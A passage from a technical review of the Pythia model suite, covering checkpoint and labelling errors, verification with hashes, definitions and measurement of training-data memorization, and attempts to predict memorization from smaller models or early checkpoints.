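To test this, Li briefly trained the 2.8B model on each dataset, starting from the published step-0 weights, and measured the distance between the resulting weights and the published ones. With 16 GPUs, the distance was 2.36 after training on the standard Pile and 2.63 after training on the deduplicated one. Training on the standard Pile gave closer weights in every set-up in which he tried both. For the 70M deduplicated model, which nobody suspects of having the same error, training on the deduplicated Pile gave closer weights. At all four steps he compared,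 the current 2.8B deduplicated model's weights were also closer to the version 0 standard model's than to the version 0 deduplicated model's. Li calls his evidence "convincing but not conclusive", which is fair, since the differences are small. Together with the data-order test, though, it leaves little doubt.

If both findings are right, two of the errors partly cancel out. The split files in the standard release are copies of the "deduplicated" model, but that model was trained on the standard Pile, so the files may be usable as a standard 2.8B model. The current suite would still lack a 2.8B model trained on deduplicated text.

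Comparing the two current 2.8B releases therefore can't show the effect of deduplication. With the split files, the models are identical at every step, which would look like proof that deduplication has no effect. With the single-file formats, the "standard" model starts far ahead and the deduplicated model gradually catches up, which could be mistaken for a difference in learning speed. The usual before-and-after test of repeated text also fails, because a model trained on the standard Pile never began a second pass through the data.

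The best substitute is the version 0 pair of 2.8B models. The inconsistencies that led EleutherAI to retrain the suite were in other sizes, so this pair was largely unaffected, but it lacks the checkpoints from before step 1,000.

How much published work the errors affect depends on which files each team loaded, and papers rarely specify this. A few cases are clearer:

- Lesci and colleagues left the 2.8B model out of their 2024 study of memorization after noticing a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the data order. The wrong training text would explain what they saw.

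- *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) includes 2.8B in a table of how well smaller deduplicated models predict what the 12B one memorizes. Its recall, 0.675, falls between the figures for 1.4B and 6.9B, so the trend would survive without it. The paper appeared within weeks of the retrained models and may have used the older ones.

- Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that the 2.8B model settled gradually toward its final state. They cannot have used the single-file standard checkpoints, which would have matched the final model from the start.

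- Xun reports using a healthy version of the 2.8B model but does not name it. By the end of training, its answer scores separated right from wrong answers better than those of the 6.9B and 12B models did (0.968 against 0.896 and 0.909, where 0.5 is chance). That surprising result is hard to interpret without knowing which weights produced it.

EleutherAI helped Li with the investigation and, according to a postscript, was fixing the corrupt files. Copies downloaded earlier will still have the faults. New uploads can't correct the text the deduplicated model was trained on unless EleutherAI has kept the weights from a correct run.

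### Wrong labels on the smallest models

*Pythia: what the released paths let us see* reports that the files published as the standard 14M and 31M models were deduplicated models until late February 2026, when EleutherAI renamed them and put standard models in their place. This would explain the conflicting descriptions of the 14M model, since EleutherAI's model card may be out of date.

The note is unsigned, but the model list accompanying van der Wal and colleagues' work supports it. The list groups the nine runs with other seeds with the standard model at 70M, 160M and 410M, but with the deduplicated model at 14M and 31M. So at the two smallest sizes, the original run differed from the other nine in its training text as well as its seed, though this does not affect comparisons among the nine.

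The error seems to have done no harm in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024), a study of how weights change during training. The study combined 14M and 31M models labeled as standard with deduplicated models of the larger sizes. If the labels were wrong, all of these models were deduplicated, and the comparison was cleaner than the paper suggests.

According to the same note, the settings for the 6.9B and 12B models were missing a value for the initial weights, so these two models started from a different kind of random initialization. This is another reason why the differences between them and the smaller models may not all be due to size.

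### Checking files with hashes

Xun recommends computing a content hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, for every checkpoint before using it. Identical files always have the same hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, different files will in practice never share one. Xun's procedure checks that every checkpoint in a run has a different hash and records the exact version of each file, so that a later upload cannot replace it unnoticed. This takes little effort because Hugging Face, the site that hosts the models, already publishes a SHA-256 hash for each large file, as in EleutherAI's *Adding safetensors variant of this model*. A researcher can therefore compare all 154 checkpoints without downloading the weights.

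Comparing file hashes between training steps would catch the single-file fault in the 2.8B model. It would miss the split files, which differ from step to step and match only the other model's files, so the comparison has to include both the standard and deduplicated versions. Identical weights can also produce different file hashes, for instance after conversion to another format, so it is safer to hash the weights after loading them.

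Comparing file hashes cannot reveal the bad 1B checkpoint, because its contents are wrong but not duplicated. A simple test is to measure the distance between each checkpoint's weights and those of its neighbours, and look for outliers. The wrong training text at 2.8B is harder to detect, since every file is distinct and the weights change smoothly. Only a test of the data order revealed it. A test that needs less compute might be to check whether a checkpoint predicts the batches it supposedly just trained on better than the batches that come next.

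### Getting the training text

The Pile has become harder to obtain. Its Books3 component consists of pirated books. In mid-2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, used copyright complaints to get copies of the Pile taken offline, and others then made versions without the copyrighted material. Some of EleutherAI's model descriptions, including the page for the old 2.8B model, still direct readers to the original website and a community mirror.

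EleutherAI's training files on Hugging Face, which are already tokenized and shuffled, are the better source for most work on Pythia. Li used them for his 2026 experiments. On its project page, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI recommends them over tokenizing the Pile again because they preserve the data order, and it provides hashes for checking the download. Merging the pieces of one version can take more than a day.

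A version of the Pile without Books3 would not line up with Pythia's training steps. EleutherAI joined the documents end to end before cutting them into sequences, so removing even one book moves the boundaries of everything after it. The tokenized files avoid this problem because they still contain the books. But anyone with the tokenizer can turn the tokens back into text, so these files could attract the same complaints as Books3. If they disappeared, the models would remain available, but new users could no longer find the exact text a checkpoint was trained on.

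The extra runs with other seeds are more exposed to this problem. The instructions in EleutherAI's *pythia-14m-seed9* require a complete copy of the Pile, which readers must download, tokenize themselves and combine with a published index for each seed.

Even with the right files, a researcher who wants to find when a passage appeared for the second time in a deduplicated model's training should search for the passage itself, not the sequence that first contained it. Lesci and colleagues point out that the second pass over the data repeats the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences, because the documents can be cut in different places.

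## What it means for a model to have memorized a text

Finding a passage in Pythia's training files shows that a model trained on it, but not that the model can reproduce it. Most Pythia studies test for reproduction by prompting the model with part of a training text, generating a continuation by greedy decoding and comparing it with the original continuation. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* calls a text k-extractable if it appears in the training data and the model generates it word for word when prompted with the k tokens before it.

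### The memorization score

The same paper uses a score that allows for partial matches. The memorization score is the share of continuation tokens that the model gets right, position by position:

score = (1/N) × Σ 1[S(M+i) = G(M+i)], for i from 1 to N

M is the length of the prompt in tokens, N is the length of the continuation, S is the training text and G is the generated text. The bracket counts as 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. One of the paper's invented examples has the prompt "The patient name is":

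| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Jane | Doe | and | she | lives | in | the | United | States | . |
| Model's output | John | Doe | and | he | lives | in | the | United | Kingdom | . |
| Match | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Seven of the ten tokens match, so the score is 0.7, even though the output gets the patient's first name, sex and country wrong. The score can also be too low. In another example, the output contains most of the right words, but an extra word shifts the rest out of position, so the score is only 0.3.

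The Pythia studies prompt the model with 32 tokens and compare its output with the next 32, mainly to save computing. Running a model over a text takes about a third of the computing needed to train on it. The team tested seven checkpoints per model, so covering all of the training text would have taken more computing than the training itself. They tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence instead. Sequences can begin anywhere in a document, so this is a fairly random 3% sample of the text.

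By this test, the standard 12B model memorized 1.62% of its training sequences, though the figure would change with the test's settings. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) found that longer prompts greatly increased the number of texts Pythia models completed exactly, while longer continuations reduced it.

### The spike at a score of 1

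The researchers who introduced the score expected sequences to become steadily rarer as the score rose, because they assumed a model has a constant chance of getting each next token right. If that chance were 60%, the model would get 32 tokens in a row right for about 12 of the 146 million sequences in a training run. The standard 12B model did so for about 2.4 million. A constant chance of 88% would produce that total, but no Pythia model predicts ordinary text nearly that well.

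The actual distribution has a large spike at a score of exactly 1. A constant error rate would produce some build-up there, because a score of 1 covers every text that the model could continue correctly for 32 tokens or more, but it would not produce a spike this large. The chance of an error must therefore vary widely between texts and be close to zero for a small minority, so the model could probably continue a typical memorized text correctly well past the 32 tokens tested.

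Chen, Han and Miyao found that in half-memorized texts, which have scores in the middle of the range, the correct tokens mostly come in one run at the start, after which the model's output diverges from the original. As models get larger, the number of complete matches grows faster than the number of partial ones.

### Other definitions of memorization

**Extraction without the training text.** Someone probing a closed model usually has no training text to use as a prompt. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) generated a billion tokens from each of several open models and searched their training data for matches. The standard 1.4B Pythia model produced about 811,000 distinct memorized passages, and the 6.9B model produced about 1.28 million. The versions trained on deduplicated data produced slightly more, although they memorize slightly less according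 to the prompted test.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the prompted test as a loose upper bound on total memorization, and extraction of this kind as a loose lower bound. Calling the prompted test an upper bound overstates its coverage, because greedy decoding misses texts that a model can easily produce.

In one example from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) prompted Pythia 12B with 50 tokens from a text and compared its next 50 with the original. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the first 36 matched. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged there and never returned to the original text. When they instead sampled at random from the 40 most probable tokens at each position, the chance of generating the entire original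 continuation was 16.2%.

They therefore ask how many attempts it takes to extract a text. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To reach a chance of p, the number of attempts must be at least:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For the example above, 4 attempts give a better than even chance and 14 give more than 90%. Researchers can calculate q in a single run, without generating all these samples, by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens.

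Greedy decoding extracted 3.07% of 10,000 Enron emails in the Pile from Pythia 12B, while repeated sampling could extract at most 16.07%. The choice of method can also reverse the ranking of two models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B but a lower rate under repeated sampling. A model might produce a text by luck if given enough attempts, so Hayes and colleagues also tested emails that were not in the training data. Pythia 2.8B almost never reproduced these, even with tens of thousands of attempts.

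**Counterfactual memorization.** None of these tests establishes that the model can produce a text because it trained on it. Counterfactual memorization measures that directly:

memorization of a text = (performance on it after training with it) − (performance on it after training without it)

Measuring this properly takes many training runs, although the difference-in-differences method of Lesci and colleagues estimates it without retraining. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, approximated it by resuming training from Pythia checkpoints twice, once on the original data and once with new texts inserted. After a single exposure in a batch of 128 sequences, the 6.9B model could reproduce about 12 tokens of a new text on average, and larger batches reduced this number. Pythia was trained with batches of 1,024 sequences, so one exposure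 is very unlikely to make an arbitrary text 32-extractable in models of this size.

### Four hard cases

The definitions differ most for texts that are easy to guess, very common or very rare. The table shows the result each definition should give in four cases.

| Text | 32-extractable? | Likely to appear without its prompt? | Chance over many samples | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
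| The numbers from 181 to 202 | Yes | Yes | High | Close to zero |
| A software licence with thousands of copies | Yes | Yes | High | Close to zero for one copy, high for all of them |
| A private address that appears once or twice | Usually not | Very unlikely | Low, but possibly not negligible | Small, possibly measurable |
| A text with one wrong token | No | Only in part | Can be high | Can be high |

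A model that can count will continue a counting sequence whether or not it trained on that sequence. Treating such continuations as memorization inflates the total and provides little information about privacy or copyright.

The counterfactual definition works poorly for a licence that appears thousands of times in the training data. Removing one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy has a counterfactual score near zero, even though the model clearly learned the licence from that data. It makes more sense to compare the model with one trained without any of the copies, but this requires finding them all, including those with slightly different wording.

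The 32-token test is a poor guide to whether a model has memorized the private address. It checks only tokens 33 to 64 of each sequence, so it has less than a 2% chance of covering any given address. Even when it does, a model that reproduces the address but gets the next word wrong fails the test. Probabilistic extraction is more relevant because, as Hayes and colleagues point out, an attacker can often check a phone number or card number by other means and needs only one success.

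The effect of one wrong token on the score depends on whether the tokens after it still match the text. If they all do, 31 of the 32 tokens match and the score is 0.97. If the fifth token is wrong and few of the later ones match, the score may be little more than 0.125. The result also depends on the length of the test. The 12B model's continuation that failed at the 37th token would have passed a 32-token check.

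### Recited, reconstructed and recollected texts

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the 32-extractable texts of the deduplicated Pythia models into three categories:

- **Recited** texts have at least six exact copies in the Pile. Most are licences, legal wording, Bible verses and web page code. One fragment of programming documentation has 18,963 copies.
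- **Reconstructed** texts have fewer copies but follow a simple repeating or incrementing pattern, such as a list of chapter numbers.
- **Recollected** texts are all the others.

The threshold of six copies has some empirical basis. Up to that point, perplexity separates memorized from unmemorized texts increasingly well as the number of copies rises, but it hardly separates them when texts are highly duplicated. Such texts are still common in the deduplicated data because EleutherAI removed near-duplicate documents but not passages that recur in otherwise different ones.

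| Model | Recited | Reconstructed | Recollected | Recollected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 362,550 | 30,430 | 18,468 | 4.5% |
| 410M | 690,726 | 46,076 | 74,238 | 9.2% |
| 1B | 878,456 | 49,253 | 105,163 | 10.2% |
| 1.4B | 887,549 | 49,435 | 111,120 | 10.6% |
| 2.8B | 1,141,180 | 52,416 | 161,620 | 11.9% |
| 6.9B | 1,416,014 | 53,968 | 210,314 | 12.5% |
| 12B | 1,566,369 | 55,114 | 249,733 | 13.3% |

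Between the 70M and 12B models, the number of recollected texts grows more than thirteenfold and the number of recited texts about fourfold. The number of reconstructed texts grows less than twofold, evidently because even the smallest model can continue most simple patterns. The comparison leaves out the 160M model because its data looked anomalous.

The paper gives the share of recollected texts for the 12B model as 11.3%, but the share calculated from its own counts is 13.3%. The same error seems to explain a surprising result about training time. Prashanth and colleagues report that the share of reconstructed texts suddenly rose from 3.0% to 4.1% near the end of the 12B model's training, and suggest a breakthrough in learning complex templates. The final share calculated from the counts is 2.9%, so the share did not rise.

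They also fitted a statistical model to each category to see which properties of a text predict memorization. In all three, a predictable continuation makes memorization more likely. For rare texts, extra copies make it more likely and rare tokens make it less likely. Beyond five copies, more duplication makes little difference. The paper's summary and detailed results disagree about whether a predictable prompt makes recitation more or less likely, so that question is best left open. Using the three categories made the predictions more accurate overall than treating all texts alike, although many of the rare texts predicted to be memorized were not.

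Recollection is the most worrying category for privacy, since it seems to show models memorizing texts after only a few exposures, but much of it may be an illusion. Huang and colleagues examined by hand the rarest 6% of a sample of texts that the 6.9B model had memorized. In 54% of cases, the text followed a template and the prompt supplied the variable part. Another 21% were variants of other texts (with different spacing or punctuation, for example), 17% continued a pattern, and 8% combined common phrases. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the text could already produce it.

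Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the categories correspond to different processes inside the model. They trained small image-recognition networks to identify a text's category from the Pythia models' attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The networks did worst on recollected texts, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 64.7%. With a simpler division into guessed, recalled and unmemorized texts, they scored at least 89% in every category. A text counts as guessed if roughly half or more of its continuation can be inferred from the prompt. The simpler division's lowest score is still higher, at 84% against 53%, after adjusting for chance, which favors three categories over four.

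Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that training on other text tends to undo what a model has learned about recited texts but has little effect on what it has learned about recollected texts. Dentan and colleagues could not have seen this difference because they studied finished models. It could explain why recited texts need so many copies. However, the study that found it used only 32 texts per category and simulated the weight updates instead of repeating the original training. For now, "recollected" is best understood as describing the training data (few exact copies, no simple pattern), not as proof of a separate kind of memory.

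### Redundancy

Factors besides the number of copies also affect how easily a model memorizes a text. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied redundancy, meaning how much of a text a reader could remove without losing information. They used about 10,000 Pythia test sequences and a looser definition of memorization, which required more than half of the token pairs in the real continuation to appear in the output. They report that about 79% of the texts memorized by this definition have low redundancy.

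That would be odd, since low redundancy should make a text harder to predict, and the true result may be the reverse. The printed formula can only give values between 1 and 2, but the reported averages run from 4.15 for the 70M model to 4.45 for the 12B model. These values look more like entropy in bits, which is at most 5 for a 32-token prompt and lower for repetitive text. If they are entropy, the "low-redundancy" texts are the repetitive ones, and the result would fit the other evidence, including the shift toward less repetitive texts in larger models.

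Zhang and colleagues also altered the prompts. When they replaced nearly all of the prompt tokens, scores fell by 0.6 for memorized texts and by 0.01 for the others. They take this as a sign that memorized texts are fragile, but the other texts' scores were already low and could not have fallen much.

Redundancy itself probably matters. Prashanth and colleagues used software to search for the best way to divide texts for predicting memorization, and it split them first by how well they compress and then by number of copies.

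### Memorized texts that failed a second test

EleutherAI's researchers published the list of texts that each Pythia model had memorized, and most later studies rely on it. Eichin and colleagues retested 64 of these texts per model, and the models did not produce the exact continuation for around 10–20% of them. Only a small fraction of tokens were wrong. Eichin and colleagues suspect that the errors came from small numerical differences between their hardware and software and those used to make the original list.

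This is plausible because a rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens comes first, and one changed token is enough to make a text fail the test. If tokens changed independently, a rate of only 0.3–0.7% per token would make 10–20% of texts fail. Chen, Han and Miyao mention that the original Pythia tests ran in half precision, which makes near-ties more sensitive to rounding.

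The list may also describe slightly different models, those with the version 0 weights. Comparing the probabilities of the top two tokens at the first error would help distinguish these explanations. A near-tie would suggest rounding, and a wide gap would suggest different weights.

Total counts of memorized texts are probably fairly reliable, because some texts that narrowly failed the original test would presumably pass on another machine, offsetting those that newly fail. Claims about a particular text are less reliable. Researchers who depend on individual texts should rerun the test on their own machines and record the probability of the whole continuation, which changes only slightly with differences in rounding.

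A strict threshold also affects when a text seems to become memorized. Eichin and colleagues found that by step 10,000 the 1B model already ranked the correct token first more than 80% of the time in texts that it would eventually memorize. Yet by the middle of training, just under half of those texts were 32-extractable.

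## Predicting which texts a model will memorize

Testing a finished model for a memorized text is fairly easy, but by then the developer has already paid for the training run. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* examines whether a developer could predict memorization earlier and at lower cost. In its scenario, an engineer is about to train a large model on data that includes a few sensitive texts, doesn't want the model to reproduce them, and can afford some cheaper test runs first. Deleting the texts would be safer, so a forecast is mainly useful when they have some value as training data.

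The study tries two kinds of predictor, a smaller model fully trained on the same data and an early checkpoint of the large model itself. If the predictor reproduces the next 32 tokens of a text exactly, the study predicts that the finished large model will too.

A false alarm does little harm, perhaps leading the engineer to remove a harmless text or abandon a cheap test run. After a miss, the engineer pays for the full run and ends up with a model that can leak the text. The study therefore prioritizes recall (the share of the large model's memorized texts that the predictor caught) over precision (the share of its alarms that were right). Recall can't be the only criterion, because a predictor that flagged every text would score a perfect 1. The 12B model memorizes about 1.6% of its training sequences, so that predictor's precision would be only about 0.016.

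### Small models against partial runs

A common formula estimates the computing needed for training as about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

C = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training Pythia 12B takes about 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion, or 2 × 10²², operations. Every Pythia model trained on the same number of tokens, so training compute is proportional to model size. For a partial 12B run, compute is proportional to the fraction of training completed. The table adds compute, as a fraction of the full 12B run, to the study's results for the standard models.

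| Predictor | Share of full 12B cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, finished | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 160M, finished | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 |
| 410M, finished | 3.4% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1B, finished | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 1.4B, finished | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 2.8B, finished | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B after 44 million | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
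| 12B after 65 million | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 6.9B, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B after 85 million | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B after 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 12B after 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

Precision is high throughout. The 12B model memorized 95.6% of the texts that the 70M model had memorized, but these made up only 19.7% of all the texts the 12B model memorized. To identify even 80% of the texts the full run will memorize, the engineer would have to use well over half the compute of that run, which defeats the purpose of predicting memorization in advance.

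At these budgets, fully trained small models have better recall than partly trained 12B models. The 1.4B model correctly predicted more of the memorized texts than the first 12B checkpoint and used less compute. The 6.9B model used the same compute as the 12B checkpoint at 85 million sequences, and its recall was 0.08 higher. The advantage of small models is slightly larger when measured in EleutherAI's recorded GPU-hours, since the 6.9B run took only 46% as many as the 12B run. Below about 1% of the full compute budget, the study found that partly trained larger models did better than smaller ones at equal compute, though recall is poor in that range.

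The comparison isn't exact. The checkpoint results cover only the first 23 million sequences, which were all the earliest checkpoint had trained on, while the small-model results appear to cover all 146 million. The formula also ignores that an engineer can continue training a checkpoint that appears not to have memorized the sensitive texts, so testing a partial run takes almost no extra compute. But the test only works if those texts come early in the data, and moving them there might itself change how well the model memorizes them.

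The study's first draft was much more optimistic. The team reported a recall of 0.918 for the earliest checkpoint and told engineers that they could rely on its negative results. They later corrected the table by swapping the precision and recall figures. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues repeat the earlier conclusion that checkpoints predict final memorization better than smaller finished models do, though they also describe the method as insufficient and the problem as open.

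Little comparable evidence exists from outside Pythia. *LLM360* (2023) ran the same 32-token test on Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 sequences from each of 360 portions of its training data. Amber memorized more than 1% of them, and memorization of individual sequences was strongly correlated across checkpoints. But the paper doesn't report recall, so it doesn't show how many texts an early checkpoint would have missed, and it covers only one model size.

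### How reassuring a clean result is

An average training sequence has about a 1.6% chance of being memorized by the 12B model. That chance falls only to about 0.8% if the first checkpoint has not memorized the sequence, and to about 0.3% if the fully trained 6.9B model has not memorized it.

These figures are averages over all training text, and most memorized texts are licences and other widely copied material. Small models are probably worse at predicting memorization of rare texts, which are more likely to be sensitive. Prashanth and colleagues counted more than 13 times as many recollected texts for the 12B model as for the 70M model. Even if the 12B model memorized every text that the 70M model recollected, the 70M model would have predicted only 7% of the 12B model's recollected texts. The limit for recited texts is 23%. For the 1.4B model, the limits are 44% for recollected texts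 and 57% for recited texts.

The same reasoning explains most of the low recall in the table:

recall = precision × (texts memorized by the predictor ÷ texts memorized by the 12B model)

Since precision is always close to 0.9 or above, recall is low mainly because small models memorize fewer texts, not because they memorize different ones.

### Is memorization "emergent"?

Researchers usually call an ability emergent when large models are far better at it than the trend among small models would suggest, often after small models have scored near zero. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* uses the word for texts that a large model memorizes when the behaviour of smaller models did not predict it, though the paper describes the two situations as "not totally analogous".

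The share of training sequences memorized rises gradually with model size, from 0.31% at 70M to 0.66% at 410M, 0.93% at 1.4B, 1.45% at 6.9B and 1.62% at 12B. Averages over groups of training batches are also predictable. Lesci and colleagues found that the pattern of memorization over the course of training correlates well between the 410M and 12B models. If any aspect of memorization is emergent, it must be the memorization of individual texts.

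Much of the apparent unpredictability may come from the yes-or-no test for memorization. Suppose a small model gives the correct next token a probability of 45% and a wrong one 50%, and a larger model reverses these figures. Greedy decoding then fails with the small model and succeeds with the large one, although each probability differs by only five percentage points. The test's length also matters. Requiring 64 matching tokens instead of 32 lowered the 70M model's recall from 0.197 to 0.140, but the 6.9B model's only from 0.795 to 0.775.

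In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that memorization is gradual. They estimated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens of a text, generates the next 50 with at most five edits, and counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. In tests of Meta's Llama 2 models on *The Great Gatsby*, a larger model could exactly reproduce many passages that a smaller model could reproduce only approximately.

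The number of extractable passages was 240 for the 7B model, 535 for the 13B and 4,324 for the 70B. The last figure is roughly in line with the 4,700 or so predicted by a power law (a straight line on logarithmic axes) drawn through the first two, since the 70B model is more than five times as large as the 13B. This evidence comes from only one book and three models. Cooper and colleagues also report that larger Pythia models assign much more probability to the exact wording of Enron emails, which is consistent with memorization increasing gradually with model size.

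Some of the increase in exact reproduction as models get larger may not be memorization. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) discounts statistically common continuations, which excludes most of the texts that models reproduce exactly. The proportion that remains generally falls as models get larger, which suggests that larger models increasingly reproduce text because they are better at predicting common wording.

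"Emergent" therefore seems too strong a word. The 2023 results show that exact reproduction by a small model poorly predicts exact reproduction by a large one, but they don't rule out other warning signs in small models. An obvious next step would be to also flag texts that a small model reproduces only partly, say with half of the tokens correct. This would lower precision but improve recall, which an engineer who mainly wants to avoid misses would accept.

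Predicting whether a model will reproduce a text exactly is hard because the prediction has to be right for every token. Chen, Han and Miyao trained a network on a Pythia model's internal representations to predict which tokens the model would reproduce. The network was right for about 80% of tokens, but its accuracy for whole continuations was low.

### Dividing up the change in loss

Eichin and colleagues use a continuous measure instead, the model's loss on a text. At each training step the loss on that text rises or falls a little, and they divide this change exactly among the things that moved the weights. These are the individual training texts in the batch, the running average of earlier gradients, and weight decay. The effect of each is:

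effect on the loss = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

Here u is the part of the weight update that comes from one source, such as a single training text. Φ is the gradient of the loss on the text being studied, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. The formula has three factors:

- **Sensitivity, ‖Φ‖**, is how strongly the loss on the text responds to changes in the weights.
- **Update size, ‖u‖**, is how far this source moved the weights.
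- **Alignment, cos(Φ, u)**, is how closely the movement matches the direction that would reduce the loss on the text. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 if the movement makes no difference, and negative if it makes the model forget.

For example, suppose the sensitivity is 2, the update size is 0.1 and the alignment is 0.3. The loss then falls by 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06. If another source moves the weights the same distance but with an alignment of −0.1, the loss rises by 0.02.

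Eichin and colleagues applied this to six deduplicated Pythia models, from 160M to 6.9B. For each model they chose 32 recited texts, 32 recollected texts and 64 controls that the finished model had not memorized, half of them rare and half duplicated. At each checkpoint they simulated one update on a batch from the end of the training data, with the chosen texts added, rather than reconstructing the original updates. They left out the running average of gradients and estimated the rest of the optimizer state from 256 sequences.

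In the 1B model, sensitivity and update size followed similar trends in all the groups. The groups differed most clearly in how well a text aligned with the update from training on it. This alignment can be below 1 because the training algorithm rescales the change to each weight. For most of training, it averaged 0.3–0.4 for recited texts, about 0.25 for recollected texts and about 0.18 for controls. One exposure to a memorized text therefore moves the weights more directly toward reproducing that text than one exposure to a control does.

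### Signs in the first thousand steps

The loss on recited texts separated from the loss on controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected texts did so by step 1,000. Both steps are within the first 1% of training, far earlier than the 2023 study's first checkpoint at around step 22,500.

For recollected texts, this early gap probably doesn't reflect memorization yet. Step 1,000 is about 1% of the way through the deduplicated data, so a text with one copy has about a 1% chance of appearing by then, and a text with five copies about 5%. Most of these texts must have had a lower loss before the model trained on them, presumably because they were easy to predict or resembled other text.

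The reason a forecast works can matter in practice, because a signal based on how easy a text is to predict would be least useful for an unusual private text, such as an address unlike anything else in the data.

Eichin and colleagues then tested whether a simple linear classifier could separate the 64 memorized texts from the 64 controls using data from a single checkpoint. They fitted it on five-sixths of the texts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with different splits until they had tested every text. Guessing would be right half the time. Up to step 256, accuracy for the 1B model was about 67–69%. At step 10,000, or 7% of the way through training, it was 84.4% using only the loss, 75.0% using only the new measures and 90.6% using both. Accuracy peaked at 96.1% at step 40,000.

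In a sample of 128 texts, the improvement from 84.4% to 90.6% means eight more were classified correctly. The gain was larger for the 6.9B model, from 77.3% to 88.3% at step 10,000, or 14 more texts. Loss becomes less informative in larger models because they also predict the controls well. The new measures seem to make up for part of that, although the evidence is still only a few texts.

### Removing the weights involved

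To test the measures, Eichin and colleagues ranked the weights by how much they had helped reduce the loss on the 64 memorized texts. They then set the top-ranked weights of the finished model to zero, excluding the embeddings. With rankings based on checkpoints up to step 2,000, zeroing 0.02% of the 1B model's eligible weights (about 160,000) stopped it from reproducing nearly all of the texts. With rankings from later checkpoints, zeroing 0.002% was enough, and this raised the loss on controls by less than 0.1.

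Disabling one attention head in the first layer of the 1B model left it able to reproduce only five recited texts and one recollected text. It also raised the loss on controls by about 0.25, a noticeable decline in general ability. The same search found no such head in models of 1.4B or larger.

This is good evidence that early checkpoints can show which weights the finished model will need to reproduce these texts, but weaker evidence that those weights store the texts. Even slight damage to the model can prevent exact reproduction. If removing the weights left each token with a 90% chance of being right, the model would reproduce a 32-token continuation only about 3% of the time. Eichin and colleagues also tested the removal on the same 64 texts they had used to choose the weights, so the effect on other memorized texts is unknown.

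### Is early forecasting practical after all?

Half of the texts in this sample were memorized, compared with about 1% of ordinary training text, so the high accuracy figures are not directly comparable with the recall of 0.5 from 2023. Suppose the classifier for the 1B model kept its 90.6% accuracy on both memorized and other texts. In a million ordinary training texts, it would catch 9,060 of the 10,000 memorized ones and raise about 93,000 false alarms. Recall would be 0.91, but precision would be about 0.09, meaning that only about one in 11 flagged texts would be memorized. That would still be a major improvement for an engineer who worries far more about misses than false alarms.

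It is unclear whether the classifier would work that well during a training run. It learned from texts already known to be memorized or not by the end of training, and an engineer partway through a run would not have those labels. The engineer would have to train the classifier on an earlier or smaller model, and Eichin and colleagues did not test whether it transfers. They also filtered out code and any text with more than five digits, which would exclude most phone and card numbers. The control texts came from the end of the training data, so most checkpoints had trained on some of the memorized texts but not on the controls. The classifier may have partly learned that difference, especially at later checkpoints.

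Eichin and colleagues also couldn't analyze the 12B model because it required too much compute, and some of the texts labelled as memorized failed when retested. They call their predictions a proof of concept and don't present them as a rival to the 2023 method. Their results still give good reason to think the 2023 study was too pessimistic about early checkpoints, because it used only exact reproduction as a signal. A fairer test would fit the classifier on one model, apply it to another at step 10,000, and count how many rare, unfiltered texts it missed.

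## Whether the timing of a text in training affects its memorization

Moving sensitive texts to the start of training lets an engineer test for memorization early, but it may also change how much of them the finished model retains. Biderman and colleagues used Pythia's fixed data order to test whether a text's position affects memorization, and concluded that it has little effect. Later experiments mostly suggest that position does matter. Models gradually lose texts that they stop training on, so they tend to retain more of the texts from late in training.

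### The Poisson result

The Pythia team had expected the order of training texts to affect memorization. Several members pictured a language model as adding new information to an internal space and then reworking the whole space into a better representation. On that view, a model has had little time to rework its most recent texts, so it should be more likely to reproduce them word for word than earlier ones. Developers could then reduce memorization just by reordering their data.

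The argument that this does not happen runs as follows:

1. The team applied the 32-token test to the start of every training sequence, which gave a list of memorized sequences in training order.
2. They divided the list into batches of 512 sequences and counted the memorized ones in each batch.
3. If position has no effect, memorized sequences should be scattered at random with a constant average rate, and the counts should follow a Poisson distribution.
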